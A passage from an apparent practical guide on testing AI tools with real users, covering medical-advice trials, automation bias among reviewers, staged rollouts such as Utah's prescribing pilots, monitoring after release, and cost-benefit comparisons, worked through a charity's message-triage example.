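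Baumann and colleagues found that the risk fell as models became more capable. The strongest model they tested was GPT-4o, so the risk is probably below 31% for the best models of late 2026. But Yang and Wang's simulation suggests that higher accuracy won't solve the problem if the remaining errors fall mainly on one group.

The charity can check for this with the labels it already has. Its 18 out of 20 in the north gives an interval of 70% to 97%, and its 10 out of 20 in the south gives 30% to 70%. The ranges barely overlap, which is reason enough to label more messages from both before comparing the regions.

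## Testing a tool in the hands of its users

The charity's test ends when the tool produces a label. Suppose the tool flags 90% of urgent messages, but staff open only 80% of those in time. Staff then open only 72% of all urgent messages in time because of a flag. They may have learned to ignore flags after a week of false alarms, which a test on labelled messages would not reveal.

More can go wrong when people talk to a model. They leave out facts because they don't know which ones matter, the conversation wanders, and they ignore or misread good advice. The tester may also measure a proxy outcome that is easy to measure, such as whether users liked the tool, instead of the outcome that matters.

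### A trial of medical advice

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial that measured what models know separately from what people gain by using them. Bean also led the review of 445 benchmarks.

Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about common conditions, including gallstones, pneumonia and bleeding around the brain. For each one they agreed on the right course of action, on a five-step scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors, who didn't know the intended answers, listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms.

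The team recruited 1,298 adults in the United Kingdom and randomly assigned them to four groups. One group used GPT-4o, one used Llama 3, and one used Command R+, which searches the web before it answers. The control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted site such as the National Health Service website. Each person worked through at most two scenarios, and each group produced 600 responses. For each scenario, participants chose a course of action and named the conditions they thought relevant. Naming one condition on the doctors' list counted as correct.

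The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models. The table compares those results with how often a relevant condition came up when participants talked to the same models.

| Model | Right action, model alone | Relevant condition, model alone | Relevant condition came up in conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 64.7% | 94.7% | 65.7% |
| Llama 3 | 48.8% | 99.2% | 67.0% |
| Command R+ | 55.5% | 90.8% | 73.2% |

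Participants using the models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases, compared with an average of 94.9% for the models alone. The odds of naming one were 1.76 times as high in the control group as among participants using the models. The groups did not differ significantly in how often they chose the right course of action. About 43% of all responses were right, compared with 20% expected from guessing.

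To find out what went wrong, the researchers read 30 of the conversations. In 16 of them, the participant's first message gave only part of the necessary information, and in seven of those the participant mentioned more symptoms later. The models also made mistakes. In one conversation, a model recommended calling a partial American phone number and also the Australian emergency number.

Even when a model suggested the right condition, participants often didn't use it. The models mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were correct. Of the conditions participants listed in their final answers, 38.7% were correct. This is only slightly higher, so participants were not very good at picking out the right suggestions.

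Two participants described the same bleed around the brain to GPT-4o, and both mentioned a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. GPT-4o told the first to rest in a dark room and the second to go to an emergency department. Only the second had written that the headache came on suddenly. That is an important warning sign, although Bean, quoted in The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026), blamed "very, very small words" for the different advice. A doctor would have asked the first participant how quickly the headache came on.

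The team also checked whether tests without human participants would have predicted these failures. They scored the models on 236 medical exam questions about the same conditions. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the questions while its users scored below 20% on the matching scenario. They then replaced the participants with a language model prompted to play a patient. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than real people did, and they did poorly on different scenarios than people did.

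### Splitting the gap into steps

Raman, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2026), in *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions*, used the trial's data to estimate how much each difference between the test and real use contributed to the fall from 95% to 34%. They changed one condition at a time:

| Condition | Correct | Fall |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors' full description, one message | 95% | |
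| Patients' own description, one message | 83% | 12 points |
| Patients' own description, full conversation | 64% | 19 points |
| Users' final answers | 34% | 30 points |

The 19 points for conversation are surprising, since a model in a conversation can ask for missing information. The transcripts suggest some reasons. In two of the 30, the model first answered correctly, then added wrong suggestions after the user gave more details. Some users also asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, which limited what the model could usefully answer.

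The figures of 12 and 19 depend on the order of the steps. Suppose the researchers had introduced conversation first, with doctors still writing the descriptions. A long conversation might do little harm when the description is complete, so accuracy might fall only from 95% to 90%. Switching to patients' descriptions would then lower it to 64%, so conversation would account for 5 points and patients' wording for 26. The total is 31 points in either order, but each change lowers accuracy more when the other is already in place, and this extra loss is attributed to whichever change comes second.

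Raman and colleagues acknowledge this and treat the figures as a rough guide to what to test first. But the split between 31 points for the first two steps and 30 for the last also depends on the order in which the changes are counted. Users' final answers were right about 53% as often as the models' suggestions (34% versus 64%). At that ratio, users of a model that was right 95% of the time would have scored about 50%. By that calculation, users' decisions lowered the score by 45 points and the other two changes lowered it by only 16. The trial is therefore better evidence that both parts are large than that they are equal.

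### Writing down what a test assumes

Raman and colleagues use this analysis to distinguish task assumptions from outcome assumptions. A tester can check task assumptions from conversations alone, for example by comparing real users' messages with the test items. Outcome assumptions concern what people do with an answer and what happens to them afterwards, so checking them requires data from outside the conversations. A better benchmark could include patients' own wording and long conversations, but it still couldn't show whether patients would follow the advice.

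They propose a checklist called a BenchmarkCard. The makers of a benchmark fill in their answers once, and anyone considering a tool then compares those answers with their own situation. The version for the medical trial looks roughly like this:

| Question | When the model is tested alone | When the public uses it |
|---|---|---|
| What is the use? | Identifying conditions and actions | Helping patients do so |
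| Who wrote the cases? | Experienced doctors | Patients |
| Do the cases contain all the facts needed? | Yes | Only partly |
| Is there one message or a conversation? | One message | A conversation |
| Is the model's answer the final decision? | Yes | No, the user decides |
| What does the score measure? | The model's correct answers | Depends on what users do with them |

The checklist is part of a procedure they call staged evaluation, which leaves the most expensive tests until last:

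1. Choose a benchmark and use its card to list how it differs from the intended use.
2. Collect data on the task assumptions, such as a sample of real users' messages.
3. Measure how much performance drops with these data, and improve the tool if the drop is large.
4. Rank the outcome assumptions by importance, and look for existing evidence on each.
5. Run a study with users, or a randomised trial, for important assumptions that still lack evidence.

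An organisation can sometimes change the set-up instead of testing an assumption. For example, if patients tend to forget good advice, a reminder may help them follow it.

Raman and colleagues answer the obvious objection about effort by saying that checking task assumptions takes only a few samples from real use. A few samples are enough to find a problem but not to measure it. With 20 conversations of each kind, a real fall from 83% to 64% would usually not be statistically significant. Raman and colleagues also concede that nobody has yet shown that the cards improve decisions, and that their breakdown covers a single trial. Even so, the six questions take perhaps half an hour to answer, and a buyer who answered only the third and fifth would have known not to rely on the 95%.

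### When the measured result improves and the real one doesn't

Many organisations judge a tool by asking the people who use it. *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) tested how well such opinions match results at two clinics in Nigeria. Health workers with less training than doctors examined each patient, wrote a care plan, and could revise it after reading a language model's comments. A doctor independently examined and treated the same patient, and later compared the original and revised plans without being told which was which. The researchers also offered patients laboratory tests for malaria, anaemia and urinary infections.

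The health workers reported that the model helped them provide better care in 95% of visits. They changed the prescriptions in 54% of the 660 plans and the tests ordered in 33%. But the doctors found something wrong with 64% of the original plans and nearly as many of the revised ones. The difference was 0.9 percentage points, well within the range of chance.

The laboratory results were no more encouraging. After reading the model's comments, health workers added 27 anaemia tests, of which one (4%) was positive, compared with a rate of 11% in the researchers' broad screening. The comments did lead health workers to drop 30 malaria tests that would have been negative, along with one that would have been positive. In that case, the model had advised confirming that the malaria test was positive before starting treatment, but the health worker removed the test from the plan and kept the drug.

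The health workers were only slightly better than chance at filtering out the model's bad advice, although many people expect users to do this. About 53% of the model's recommendations would have brought a plan closer to the doctor's, compared with 58% of the recommendations that the health workers followed. Poor notes explain a little of the bad advice. When the researchers gave the model the doctor's description of the symptoms instead of the notes, its advice on tests improved, but it still made more than one recommendation per patient that led away from the doctor's plan.

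The result also depended on who judged the plans. Senior academic doctors reviewed the plans for 59 selected patients using only the records, and the share in which they found errors was 16 percentage points lower for the revised plans than for the originals. The doctors who had examined the same patients found no significant improvement. The academics may have known more about long-term risks, particularly of high blood pressure, but the doctors on site knew more about the patients, so it isn't clear who was right. Using only one of these groups would have hidden the disagreement and made the result seem more certain than it was.

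Software has a similar problem, on a larger scale. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub as they adopted AI tools. Developers who used every generation of tool, from autocomplete to agents that work unsupervised, recorded 180% more code changes. They worked on 50% more projects and published 30% more releases, the finished versions that users can install. More new apps also appeared in several app stores, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of the four stores studied.

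Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to the work that people still do, such as reviewing code and preparing releases. Suppose writing code takes 40 of the 100 hours needed for a release, and AI makes the writing 2.8 times as fast. Writing now takes about 14 hours and the other work still takes 60, so the release takes about 74 hours and the developer can produce 35% more releases in the same time. A manager who counted code changes would overestimate the benefit about fivefold.

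The study compared developers who adopted AI with similar developers a year earlier. It was not a randomised trial, so other changes may account for part of the effect. It also had little information on the quality of the software and didn't cover programs that companies write for their own use. A 30% rise in releases would still be a considerable gain for most software firms.

Users' own sense of speed can be even less reliable than a count of code changes. In METR's early-2025 trial, developers took 19% longer with AI but believed they had been faster, as Dubach notes in *93% of Developers Use AI Coding Tools. Productivity Hasn't Moved* (2026). METR's later estimates are not reliable enough to show whether AI now makes developers faster.

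### Evidence that users do benefit

The medical trial took place between August and October 2024, and the models it tested are now old. An OpenAI spokesperson told The Star that the company had phased out the tested model, and that current ChatGPT models are about six times as likely to ask a follow-up question. In the same article, Ethan Goh of Stanford University noted that people may ask about an invented illness differently from how they ask about their own. For example, someone in real pain can say where it hurts without rereading notes.

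*SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026), a much larger study, supports the idea that follow-up questions help. In this Google experiment, 13,917 Fitbit app users discussed their own symptoms with one of five versions of an AI agent, chosen at random. One version let the user lead the conversation. The other four interviewed the user before giving a final list of possible diagnoses, and their lists were about 28% more accurate on average. For 517 users who later reported a diagnosis from a clinician, the agent's top five suggestions were right more often than those of doctors who read the same conversations.

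These results suggest that a better-designed tool can recover much of the 31 points lost through incomplete descriptions and wandering conversations. We can infer little from them about the other 30 points, because Breda and colleagues scored the agent's list, not what users decided to do. The doctors in the comparison also could not ask their own questions or examine anyone. Bean and colleagues were unsure whether better models would help real users or merely widen the gap between how a model performs alone and how it performs in use. OpenAI's figure on follow-up questions doesn't settle that either.

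Evidence on clinicians' decisions and patients' health comes from Kenya, where the clinic network Penda Health uses a tool that checks clinicians' notes as they type and warns them of possible errors. An early field study, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (2025), covered nearly 40,000 visits. According to Devex's *Africa's AI health moment is here*, the tool reduced diagnostic errors by 16% and treatment errors by 13%. One clinician told the American broadcaster Michigan Public (2026) that it had helped her catch an infant's heart defect she would otherwise have missed.

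*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (2026), a later randomised trial of the same tool with 9,691 patients at 16 clinics, measured how often treatment failed within 14 days. Independent reviewers again gave higher ratings to the notes and treatment plans of clinicians who had the tool. But the medical reference service epocrates reports that treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other group, and the difference was not significant.

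The tool may still help patients. If the two groups were of equal size, the 95% interval for the difference runs from about 0.4 points fewer failures to 0.8 points more, and allowing for similarities between patients of the same clinician would widen it. The tool could therefore prevent nearly a fifth of failures without the trial detecting it. Most primary care patients also recover whatever the clinician writes, which leaves little room for better notes to improve the average. There is good evidence that the tool improves records, but not yet that it improves patients' health.

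### When a randomised trial is worth its cost

A randomised trial makes sense when the benefit depends on what users do, a wrong decision would harm many people or badly harm a few, and the organisation would act on the result either way. A health service that plans to send millions of callers to a chatbot meets all three conditions, but an office of six people choosing software for meeting minutes does not. A trial also makes no sense for a tool that has already failed a cheaper test.

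The cost depends largely on how common the outcome is. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between two groups, at the usual 5% level of significance, each group needs about

n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

people, where p₁ and p₂ are the expected rates in the two groups. To detect a rise from 43% to 53% in people choosing the right action, this gives 388 people per group. To detect a fall in treatment failures from 2% to 1.5%, it gives about 10,800. This is why testers turn to proxy outcomes, and a proxy is reasonable if earlier research has shown that it moves with the real outcome.

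Trials with invented cases can be quite cheap. Bean and colleagues paid each participant £2.25, or less than £3,000 for the 1,298 people in the results, though the doctors' and researchers' time must have cost far more. A charity with a few thousand pounds could run a smaller version with two groups.

### What a small organisation can do

Most of what Bean and colleagues learned about the causes of failure came from reading 30 conversations, which anyone can do. Suppose the charity wants a chatbot on its website to direct people to the right service. It could ask 20 people who resemble its clients to act out past cases, with the details changed, and to say at the end which service they would contact. Staff would then count how many people gave the chatbot the necessary facts, how many of those were told the right service, and how many of those chose it. If the counts were 14, 12 and seven,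 most of the failures would be at the first and last steps, so a more knowledgeable model would help less than better questions and a clearer final answer.

A result of seven out of 20 has a 95% confidence interval of 18% to 57%, which is too wide for comparing two chatbots but good enough for finding a serious fault. The 20 people should include some with little experience of such tools, because a test on enthusiasts alone would overstate the benefit to everyone else. Utrecht University's *Productivity of AI use in software coding not equal among users* describes a study of programmers in which AI raised output by 3.6%, with all of the gain going to experienced users.

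For tools that advise staff, the charity can copy the design of the Nigerian study. A member of staff decides on a case, reads the tool's advice and then decides again. A colleague later rates both decisions without knowing which came first. Because both decisions concern the same case, the test needs fewer cases than one that compares two separate groups. The charity should shuffle the order in which the colleague sees the decisions. In Nigeria, a software error meant that the doctors rating the plans initially always saw the unassisted one first, and the researchers had to leave 169 visits out of that part of the analysis. A weakness of the design is that people who have already committed to a decision may rely on the tool less than they would on a busy afternoon.

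The charity can test everyday use by tossing a coin each morning to decide whether staff work from the model's flags or from the old keyword list. After two months, it compares how long urgent messages waited for an answer on the two kinds of day, which is closer to what matters than the number of flags or how much staff like the tool. It should analyze the results by day, not by message, because messages on the same day share the same staff and workload.

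When a mistake could injure someone, a closely supervised pilot should come before any of these tests on live cases. Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) describes one in which physicians watched every conversation and could stop it. They never had to stop one on the safety grounds set in advance, though they corrected or added to as many as six. Even with no stops in 98 conversations, the true rate of such stops could be as high as 3%. The pilot could show that the chatbot was safe enough to study further under supervision, but without a comparison group it could not show that patients were better off with it.

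## Adapting a tool that falls short

The charity's tool caught 28 of 40 urgent messages, and it needed 36 to pass. The charity can't yet decide from this score whether to drop the tool, because failures range from those that take an afternoon to fix to those that can't be fixed. Staff should read the 12 missed messages before they change anything.

### Finding the cause of each failure

Staff can test a suspected cause by changing one thing and running the message again. They should run it several times, since a label can also change by chance. If rewording alone corrects the label, the error was an alignment failure, and a simple fix will probably be enough. The examples in the table are invented.

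| Cause | Example | What to try | Remedy if it works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unclear instructions | Bailiffs arrive tomorrow, and the prompt doesn't say whether losing a home counts as harm | State the rule | Clearer instructions and examples |
| Missing information | "It has happened again" | Add the sender's earlier message | Supply documents |
| A step the model does badly | Insulin runs out "on the 14th", and today is the 13th | Ask only how many days are left | Run code, or split the job into steps |
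| Unwarranted guessing | "I can't do this any more" | Allow the answer "unsure" | Pass the message to a person |
| Users' handling | Staff opened a flagged message two days late | Compare the times of flagging and opening | Change how staff receive flags |

The charity's test ended when the tool produced a label, so late opening can't explain any of the 12 misses. The charity has to look for late opening in the records of a live trial. If staff ignore correct flags, fewer false alarms or a louder alert might help, but a new model won't.

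Suppose five of the misses come from unclear instructions, two from missing information, two from dates and three from guessing. The charity would start with the instructions, which are easy to change and account for the most misses. It should also sort the 12 false alarms by cause, because a change that makes the tool flag more messages will add to them. The pass mark allows 18 false alarms among 360 routine messages, so the tool can raise only six more.

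### Better instructions and more information

The charity could add to the prompt that losing a home counts as harm, and include a few labelled examples, one of them a long message that mentions the danger only at the end. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) tested two models, Qwen2.5-VL and Pixtral-Large, on material containing 145 planted errors. With an ordinary prompt, the models found only a small fraction of the errors. Adding a sentence that told them to verify what they read roughly doubled that fraction, but they still missed many errors. A better prompt may therefore improve a tool greatly without making it good enough.

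Better prompts can also make staff more willing to use a tool. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) followed 75 health professionals in New York whose software drafted replies to patients. Their use of the drafts rose from 12% to 20% as the health system refined its prompts. The study had no comparison group, so other changes may have contributed.

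No instruction can supply a fact the model doesn't have. An office can give the model the relevant documents with each request, or connect it to software that searches the files and adds the passages it finds. *Use of a Medical Communication Framework* (2025) found that a carefully prompted model still fell short in replying to patients when it had no access to their clinic notes. In the British trial of medical advice, patients' incomplete descriptions also lowered the models' accuracy.

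More material can also make a tool worse. The two models that reviewed planted errors found fewer when the researchers supplied the figures as well as the text. The charity should therefore add one kind of document at a time and rerun all its development messages, including those the tool already labelled correctly. Some gaps will remain because nobody at the charity knows the missing fact, so someone will have to ask the sender.

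### Code and checked steps

A model that miscounts days can write a short program to count them, or call a calendar tool. This can help a great deal when a program can do the hard part, as when GPT-5.4 used Python to solve 79 of 80 problems in an obscure programming language. But the model still has to read the right date from the message, or the label will be wrong even if the calculation is correct. The model may also accept another program's output too readily. *Trusting the Tool* was designed to measure this risk in models that read reports from security scanners.

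Splitting the job can also help with a difficult step. The charity could have the model copy out any words that suggest danger and then estimate how soon the harm might come. A fixed rule would then assign the label. A simple program can confirm that the copied words appear in the message. Splitting alone doesn't guarantee an improvement. If each of three steps is right 95% of the time and their errors are unrelated, all three are right only 86% of the time. If checks catch and correct four fifths of the errors at each step, the figure rises to 97%.

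The checker can be another model. *Large Language Models for Oncology Guideline Maintenance*, a 2026 case study, ran Gemini and GPT in sequence on cancer treatment guidelines. The models found a median of 16.5 formal errors per document and flagged some content inconsistencies that human reviewers had missed, including mathematically invalid scoring formulas. The median includes only errors the models found, so it doesn't show how many they missed.

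The models also needed an explicit instruction to audit. When asked to update a guideline instead, they copied an invalid trial number from a published source. An office that wants a check should make it a separate step with its own prompt, because a request to "write this carefully" may not produce one.

### Passing doubtful messages to people

Three of the charity's misses were guesses on messages that could be read either way. The remedy is for the tool to abstain on such messages and pass them to a person. In the experiment by Kalai and colleagues, a model that abstained whenever its two answers disagreed gave far fewer wrong answers, but also fewer right ones.

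The charity needs a measure of how uncertain the model is. Some products report the probability of each label. Otherwise, staff can ask for an urgency score from 0 to 100, run each message several times and count the disagreements, or compare the answers of different models. How confident the model should be before it answers without staff review depends on the harm a miss would do, but answers given with 95% confidence may be right much less often than that. Staff can more safely use the scores only to rank messages, and choose the cut-off using messages whose correct labels are known.

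Suppose the charity keeps its original prompt. Staff already read the 40 messages the tool flags. They now also read 80 of the 360 it labelled routine, choosing those with the least certain labels. These 80 include 9 of the 12 urgent messages the tool missed, so the catch rate rises from 28 to 37 of 40, or 92.5%, above the pass mark. At two minutes a message, the extra reading takes 2 hours 40 minutes, compared with 12 hours for all 360. A random 80 would have contained only two or three of the missed messages, so ranking by certainty is useful on this sample.

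The charity must still confirm the result on fresh messages, because it chose the method after seeing where the misses were. Suppose it tried five measures of doubt, each of which would find an average of 7 in every 12 missed messages, for a failing catch rate of 87.5%. If the measures' errors are unrelated, there is a 65% chance that at least one of them finds nine or more in this sample and passes, even though none of the five is good enough.

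To avoid this, the charity settles on the model, prompt, measure and cut-off first, then labels a new random sample and runs the whole procedure on it once. The new sample should be larger than the old one, because even without such selection, a result of 37 out of 40 has a 95% confidence interval of 80% to 97%.

The cut-off also has to be a fixed score, because live messages arrive one at a time and nobody knows in advance which 80 will be the most doubtful. The number of messages below the cut-off will vary, so the charity needs enough staff for a week when it is high. Even then, three urgent messages remain among the 280 that nobody reads early. The model classified them as routine with fairly high confidence, and abstention doesn't catch confident mistakes.

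### How often reviewers miss errors

The figure of 37 also depends on staff recognising all nine urgent messages when they read them. If they recognise only six, the catch rate is 85% and the tool fails again.

Evidence from medicine suggests this assumption needs testing. For the PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses to Patient Portal*, Biro and colleagues (2025) gave 20 primary care physicians 18 patient messages with AI-written draft replies. Four of the drafts contained errors. On average, the physicians missed two thirds of the faulty drafts, and only one corrected all four. In a survey, 90% of them agreed the drafts were trustworthy.

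The usual explanation is automation bias, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes as relying too much on automated output while discounting information that contradicts it. People follow wrong advice and overlook problems the system failed to flag. The charity's readers have an easier job than the physicians because they judge the message itself instead of a fluent reply to it. They will keep that advantage only if the screen doesn't show them the tool's "routine" label.

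Training physicians in AI does not seem to be enough to protect them from its errors. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* describes a trial with 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. Those who could consult AI suggestions containing deliberate errors scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning than those who could consult error-free suggestions.

Reviewers often don't check everything. In the survey *Trusted but Not Fully Verified*, clinicians reported verifying about 70% of AI-drafted content on average. Those who trusted the tools more tended to check less, and those who had seen errors tended to check more. The survey can't show whether clinicians were careless or sensibly focused on the riskiest passages.

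Review works much better for some kinds of error than for others. *For the record*, a review of research on software that writes notes from speech, reports that human checking reduced clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. People may catch so many of these errors because a misheard word often looks wrong on the page. Omissions are harder to catch because the reader has to notice that something is missing. For example, a reviewer is likely to approve an otherwise tidy summary that leaves out a penicillin allergy.

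Better design can help reviewers. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a randomised trial in which 72 physicians judged six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, half of it deliberately wrong. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a traffic light based on ratings from three different models. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher, with a confidence interval of 1.4 to 13.9. The trial tested both signals together, so we can't tell which one helped.

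*Trusting the Tool* cites earlier research in which people relied less on a system's advice when they had to make their own decision before seeing it. Explanations from the system could increase over-reliance, and reduced it only when checking the answer was easier than doing the task alone. A link to the exact sentence in the patient's notes is therefore probably more useful than a paragraph explaining the system's reasoning.

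An office can test its reviewers by adding a few cases with known errors to their normal work and counting how many they catch. It should tell staff that it does this, and remove the planted errors before anything goes out. It should also time the reviews, because thorough review can use up all the time the tool was supposed to save. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) reports that researchers who analyzed 146,000 conversations between patients and physicians concluded that editing AI drafts may take longer than writing the replies.

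### Fine-tuning and narrower tasks

If prompts and checks are not enough, an office can fine-tune a model by training it further on examples of the task. Because fine-tuning changes the model's parameters, it can teach distinctions that are hard to put into words. It can work well even with small models, as it did with BERT in the survey by Vafa and colleagues.

The charity would struggle to do this. To get 1,000 urgent examples, it would have to label about 10,000 messages, which would take one person roughly 83 hours at half a minute each. Using old staff decisions as labels would be quicker, but the model would learn to repeat the staff's mistakes. When the supplier retires the underlying model, the charity would have to train and test again.

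Fine-tuning also ties a tool to the period and kinds of cases its examples cover. *Leveraging large language models for generating responses to patient messages* describes models that Vanderbilt University Medical Center built on its past replies. The collection ended in March 2023, so those replies can't reflect later changes in medical guidelines. The fine-tuned model in the study by Zhou and colleagues trailed the model it was compared with by the most on unfamiliar tasks. Facts that change belong in documents supplied with each request, where staff can update them.

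An office can also narrow the task to the part the tool does well. Suppose 300 of the charity's 400 messages are short and in English, and the tool caught 22 of the 24 urgent ones among them. It caught only six of the 16 urgent messages in the other 100. If staff read all of those 100 themselves and miss none, they and the tool together catch 38 of the 40 urgent messages. Staff then read 100 messages instead of the 80 doubtful ones, but the rule is simpler and doesn't depend on the model's confidence. The charity has to confirm this rule on new messages too, since it chose the rule by looking at the results.

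Narrowing a tool's use can remove unnecessary work, though it doesn't improve the model and saves less work than the buyer had hoped. The New York software drafted a reply to every patient message, although 80% of the messages never received a response. Staff would have had far fewer drafts to look at if the software had first picked out the messages that needed a reply.

### Utah's prescribing pilots

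Two pilots in Utah combine a narrow task with human review that becomes lighter over time. In the older one, an AI system from Doctronic renews existing prescriptions for 30, 60 or 90 days. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* bars the system from issuing new prescriptions, handling controlled drugs or changing a treatment plan. Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now* reports that a physician must review the first 250 renewals in each class of drug, and about 10% at random after that. Counting each class separately is sensible, because good results with one kind of drug are weak evidence of good results with another.

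In the first five months, the system recommended renewal in 72% of cases and physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. The sample was small and the physicians worked for Doctronic, so the state has begun an independent review. Eleven of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board had already signed a letter of concern in April. The Utah Department of Commerce replied in *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), which describes a requirement that the system pass complex or conflicting cases to a physician.

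The newer pilot, which began in October 2026, goes further by letting an AI system from Nolla Health issue first prescriptions for acne. KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* explains that it covers mild to moderate acne, and that clinicians take over when a patient needs anything other than a treatment applied to the skin. ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) describes three stages:

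1. For the first 100 patients, two physicians review and approve every prescription before the patient receives it. This lasts at least four weeks.
2. Up to the 500th patient, the system prescribes directly, and a physician reviews every case afterwards, at least once a week. This lasts at least eight weeks.
3. After that, a physician checks a 10% sample each month, along with every case that involves a side effect or that the system passed to a clinician.

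To move to the next stage, the company needs 95% agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events and written approval from the state. Utah's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) runs for 12 months and forbids the company from using its terms of service to exclude liability for physical harm. It also states that the permission is not an endorsement.

This design's great strength is that its conditions were written down before anyone saw results. The numbers are less reassuring than they look. If physicians agree with 95 of the first 100 prescriptions, the long-run rate could be anywhere from 89% to 98%. If none of the 100 patients has a serious adverse event, the true rate could still be as high as 3%, and if none of 500 does, it could be as high as 0.6%. The company had already tested the system on more than 10,000 cases, but those tests could not show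 what happens to patients who use the treatment.

The agreement rate may also be too high, because the physicians see the system's prescription before they judge it. A stricter test would have them write their own prescription first for some of the patients. A 10% sample will also miss most rare mistakes. If the system issues 200 prescriptions in a month and two are seriously wrong, a sample of 20 has only a 19% chance of including either one. The pilot therefore relies heavily on patients and the weekly check-ins to catch problems, which is more reasonable for acne cream than for heart medication.

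The charity can copy the staged rollout at almost no cost. For the first month, the tool labels messages, but staff read everything as usual without seeing the labels. In the second month, staff read flagged and doubtful messages first but finish the rest by the end of the day. After that, they leave the rest for the ordinary queue only if the tool has met conditions set in advance.

### Retesting after release

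A tool that passed in March may fail in September because the supplier has changed the model, a colleague has tidied the prompt, or the public is writing about different problems. *Leveraging prompt-driven generative AI for systematic reviews in digital psychiatry* reports that, in published studies, models used to pick out relevant research articles found between about 46% and 98% of them, depending on the prompt, the data and the set-up.

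After a change to the model or prompt, the charity reruns its labelled messages and reads every one whose label has changed. The total score can stay the same when a new version corrects five old misses and adds five new ones, perhaps all from people writing in a second language. The charity should also record which version produced each label, so that it can tell whether a run of misses began with an update. *Implementing Artificial Intelligence in Daily Clinical Practice* recommends keeping this record, along with regular audits and agreed triggers for suspending the tool.

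Suppliers can also change a model without telling anyone. *Regulating the drafting fiction*, an analysis of official guidance on AI tools that write medical notes, finds that the guidance relies mainly on clinicians to check the output. It argues that unstable models undermine this safeguard, since a clinician who has learned where one version goes wrong may look in the wrong places after an update. Running the same 50 messages through the model every week would give the charity some warning of such changes.

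Old messages can't show whether people have started writing differently. Some signs of a change are easy to track, such as the average length of messages, the languages they are in and the share the tool flags each week. If the tool usually flags 10% and suddenly flags 4%, somebody should find out why. A steady share is only weak evidence that the tool still works well, because new misses and new false alarms can cancel out.

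The charity therefore also needs to label a regular sample of new messages. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, 31 physicians used a tool that drafted 7,545 notes in two months, and evaluated 356 of them. They looked for wrongly included material, omissions, invented statements and bias, and rated each error from 0 to 5 for the harm it could do if nobody corrected it. The severity rating is worth copying, because ten trivial errors and one dangerous one need different responses. The sample should be random, since staff who choose for themselves may pick messages that are short or already look odd.

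The charity can learn most from checking messages that the tool neither flagged nor passed to staff, because nobody else is looking for urgent ones there. In its test, three of the 280 messages in this group were urgent, or about 1%. Suppose volunteers label 100 randomly chosen messages from this group each month, and the charity investigates if they find four or more urgent ones. If nothing has changed, this will cause a false alarm in about 2% of months. If the misses triple, which would lower the catch rate from 92.5% to 77.5%, the check has a 40% chance of detecting the increase in any one month and a nearly 80% chance within three months.

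Three months is a long time if people are in danger, and the charity can shorten it by labelling more messages. It should also add these to its test collection and retire some of the old ones. After a year of adjusting the prompt to the same 400 messages, a good score on them would mostly show that the prompt had been fitted to those messages.

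## Deciding to restrict or abandon a tool

A tool can meet its pass mark and still not be worth using, because the pass mark leaves out the time people spend checking its work. Other tools keep failing after several rounds of fixes. In both cases, the office has to compare using the tool with what it would do otherwise.

### Comparing costs case by case

A tool is worth using if, for the average case,

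labour saved > cost of checking + (cost of the tool's errors − cost of the alternative's errors)

The labour saved is the value of the work staff no longer do, minus the price of the tool. Checking includes correcting the errors it finds. The expected harm from errors covers only those that checking misses, and is the rate of each kind of error multiplied by the harm it does. The alternative is the best one available, which may be staff, a keyword list or a cheaper tool. Money already spent on the tool doesn't count, because the office can't recover it by continuing to use the tool.

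Suppose the charity's staff answer emails about housing. Their time costs 30p a minute, so a reply that takes 12 minutes to write costs £3.60. A model can draft the reply for a 10p fee after a minute of staff preparation, which saves £3.20. But someone then has to check every statement against the client's file and the current rules and make corrections, which takes 11 minutes and costs £3.30. Even if the replies are as accurate as before, the charity spends 10p more on each one.

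If staff check less carefully, spending four minutes on each draft, checking costs only £1.20. But suppose wrong advice then goes out in 3% of replies, compared with 1% when staff write them, and each wrong reply costs an average of £150 to put right. The extra errors cost 2% × £150 = £3.00 a reply, and the loss grows to £1.00.

A rare, grave error can outweigh a tool's savings even when nobody spends time checking its output. Suppose another tool closes messages that need no answer, such as thank-you notes, and saves two minutes, or 60p, on each message it handles. For every 10,000 messages, it closes 3 from people in danger, while staff would overlook 1. If the charity puts the harm from each such error at £10,000, the extra errors cost an average of £2.00 a message, more than three times the saving.

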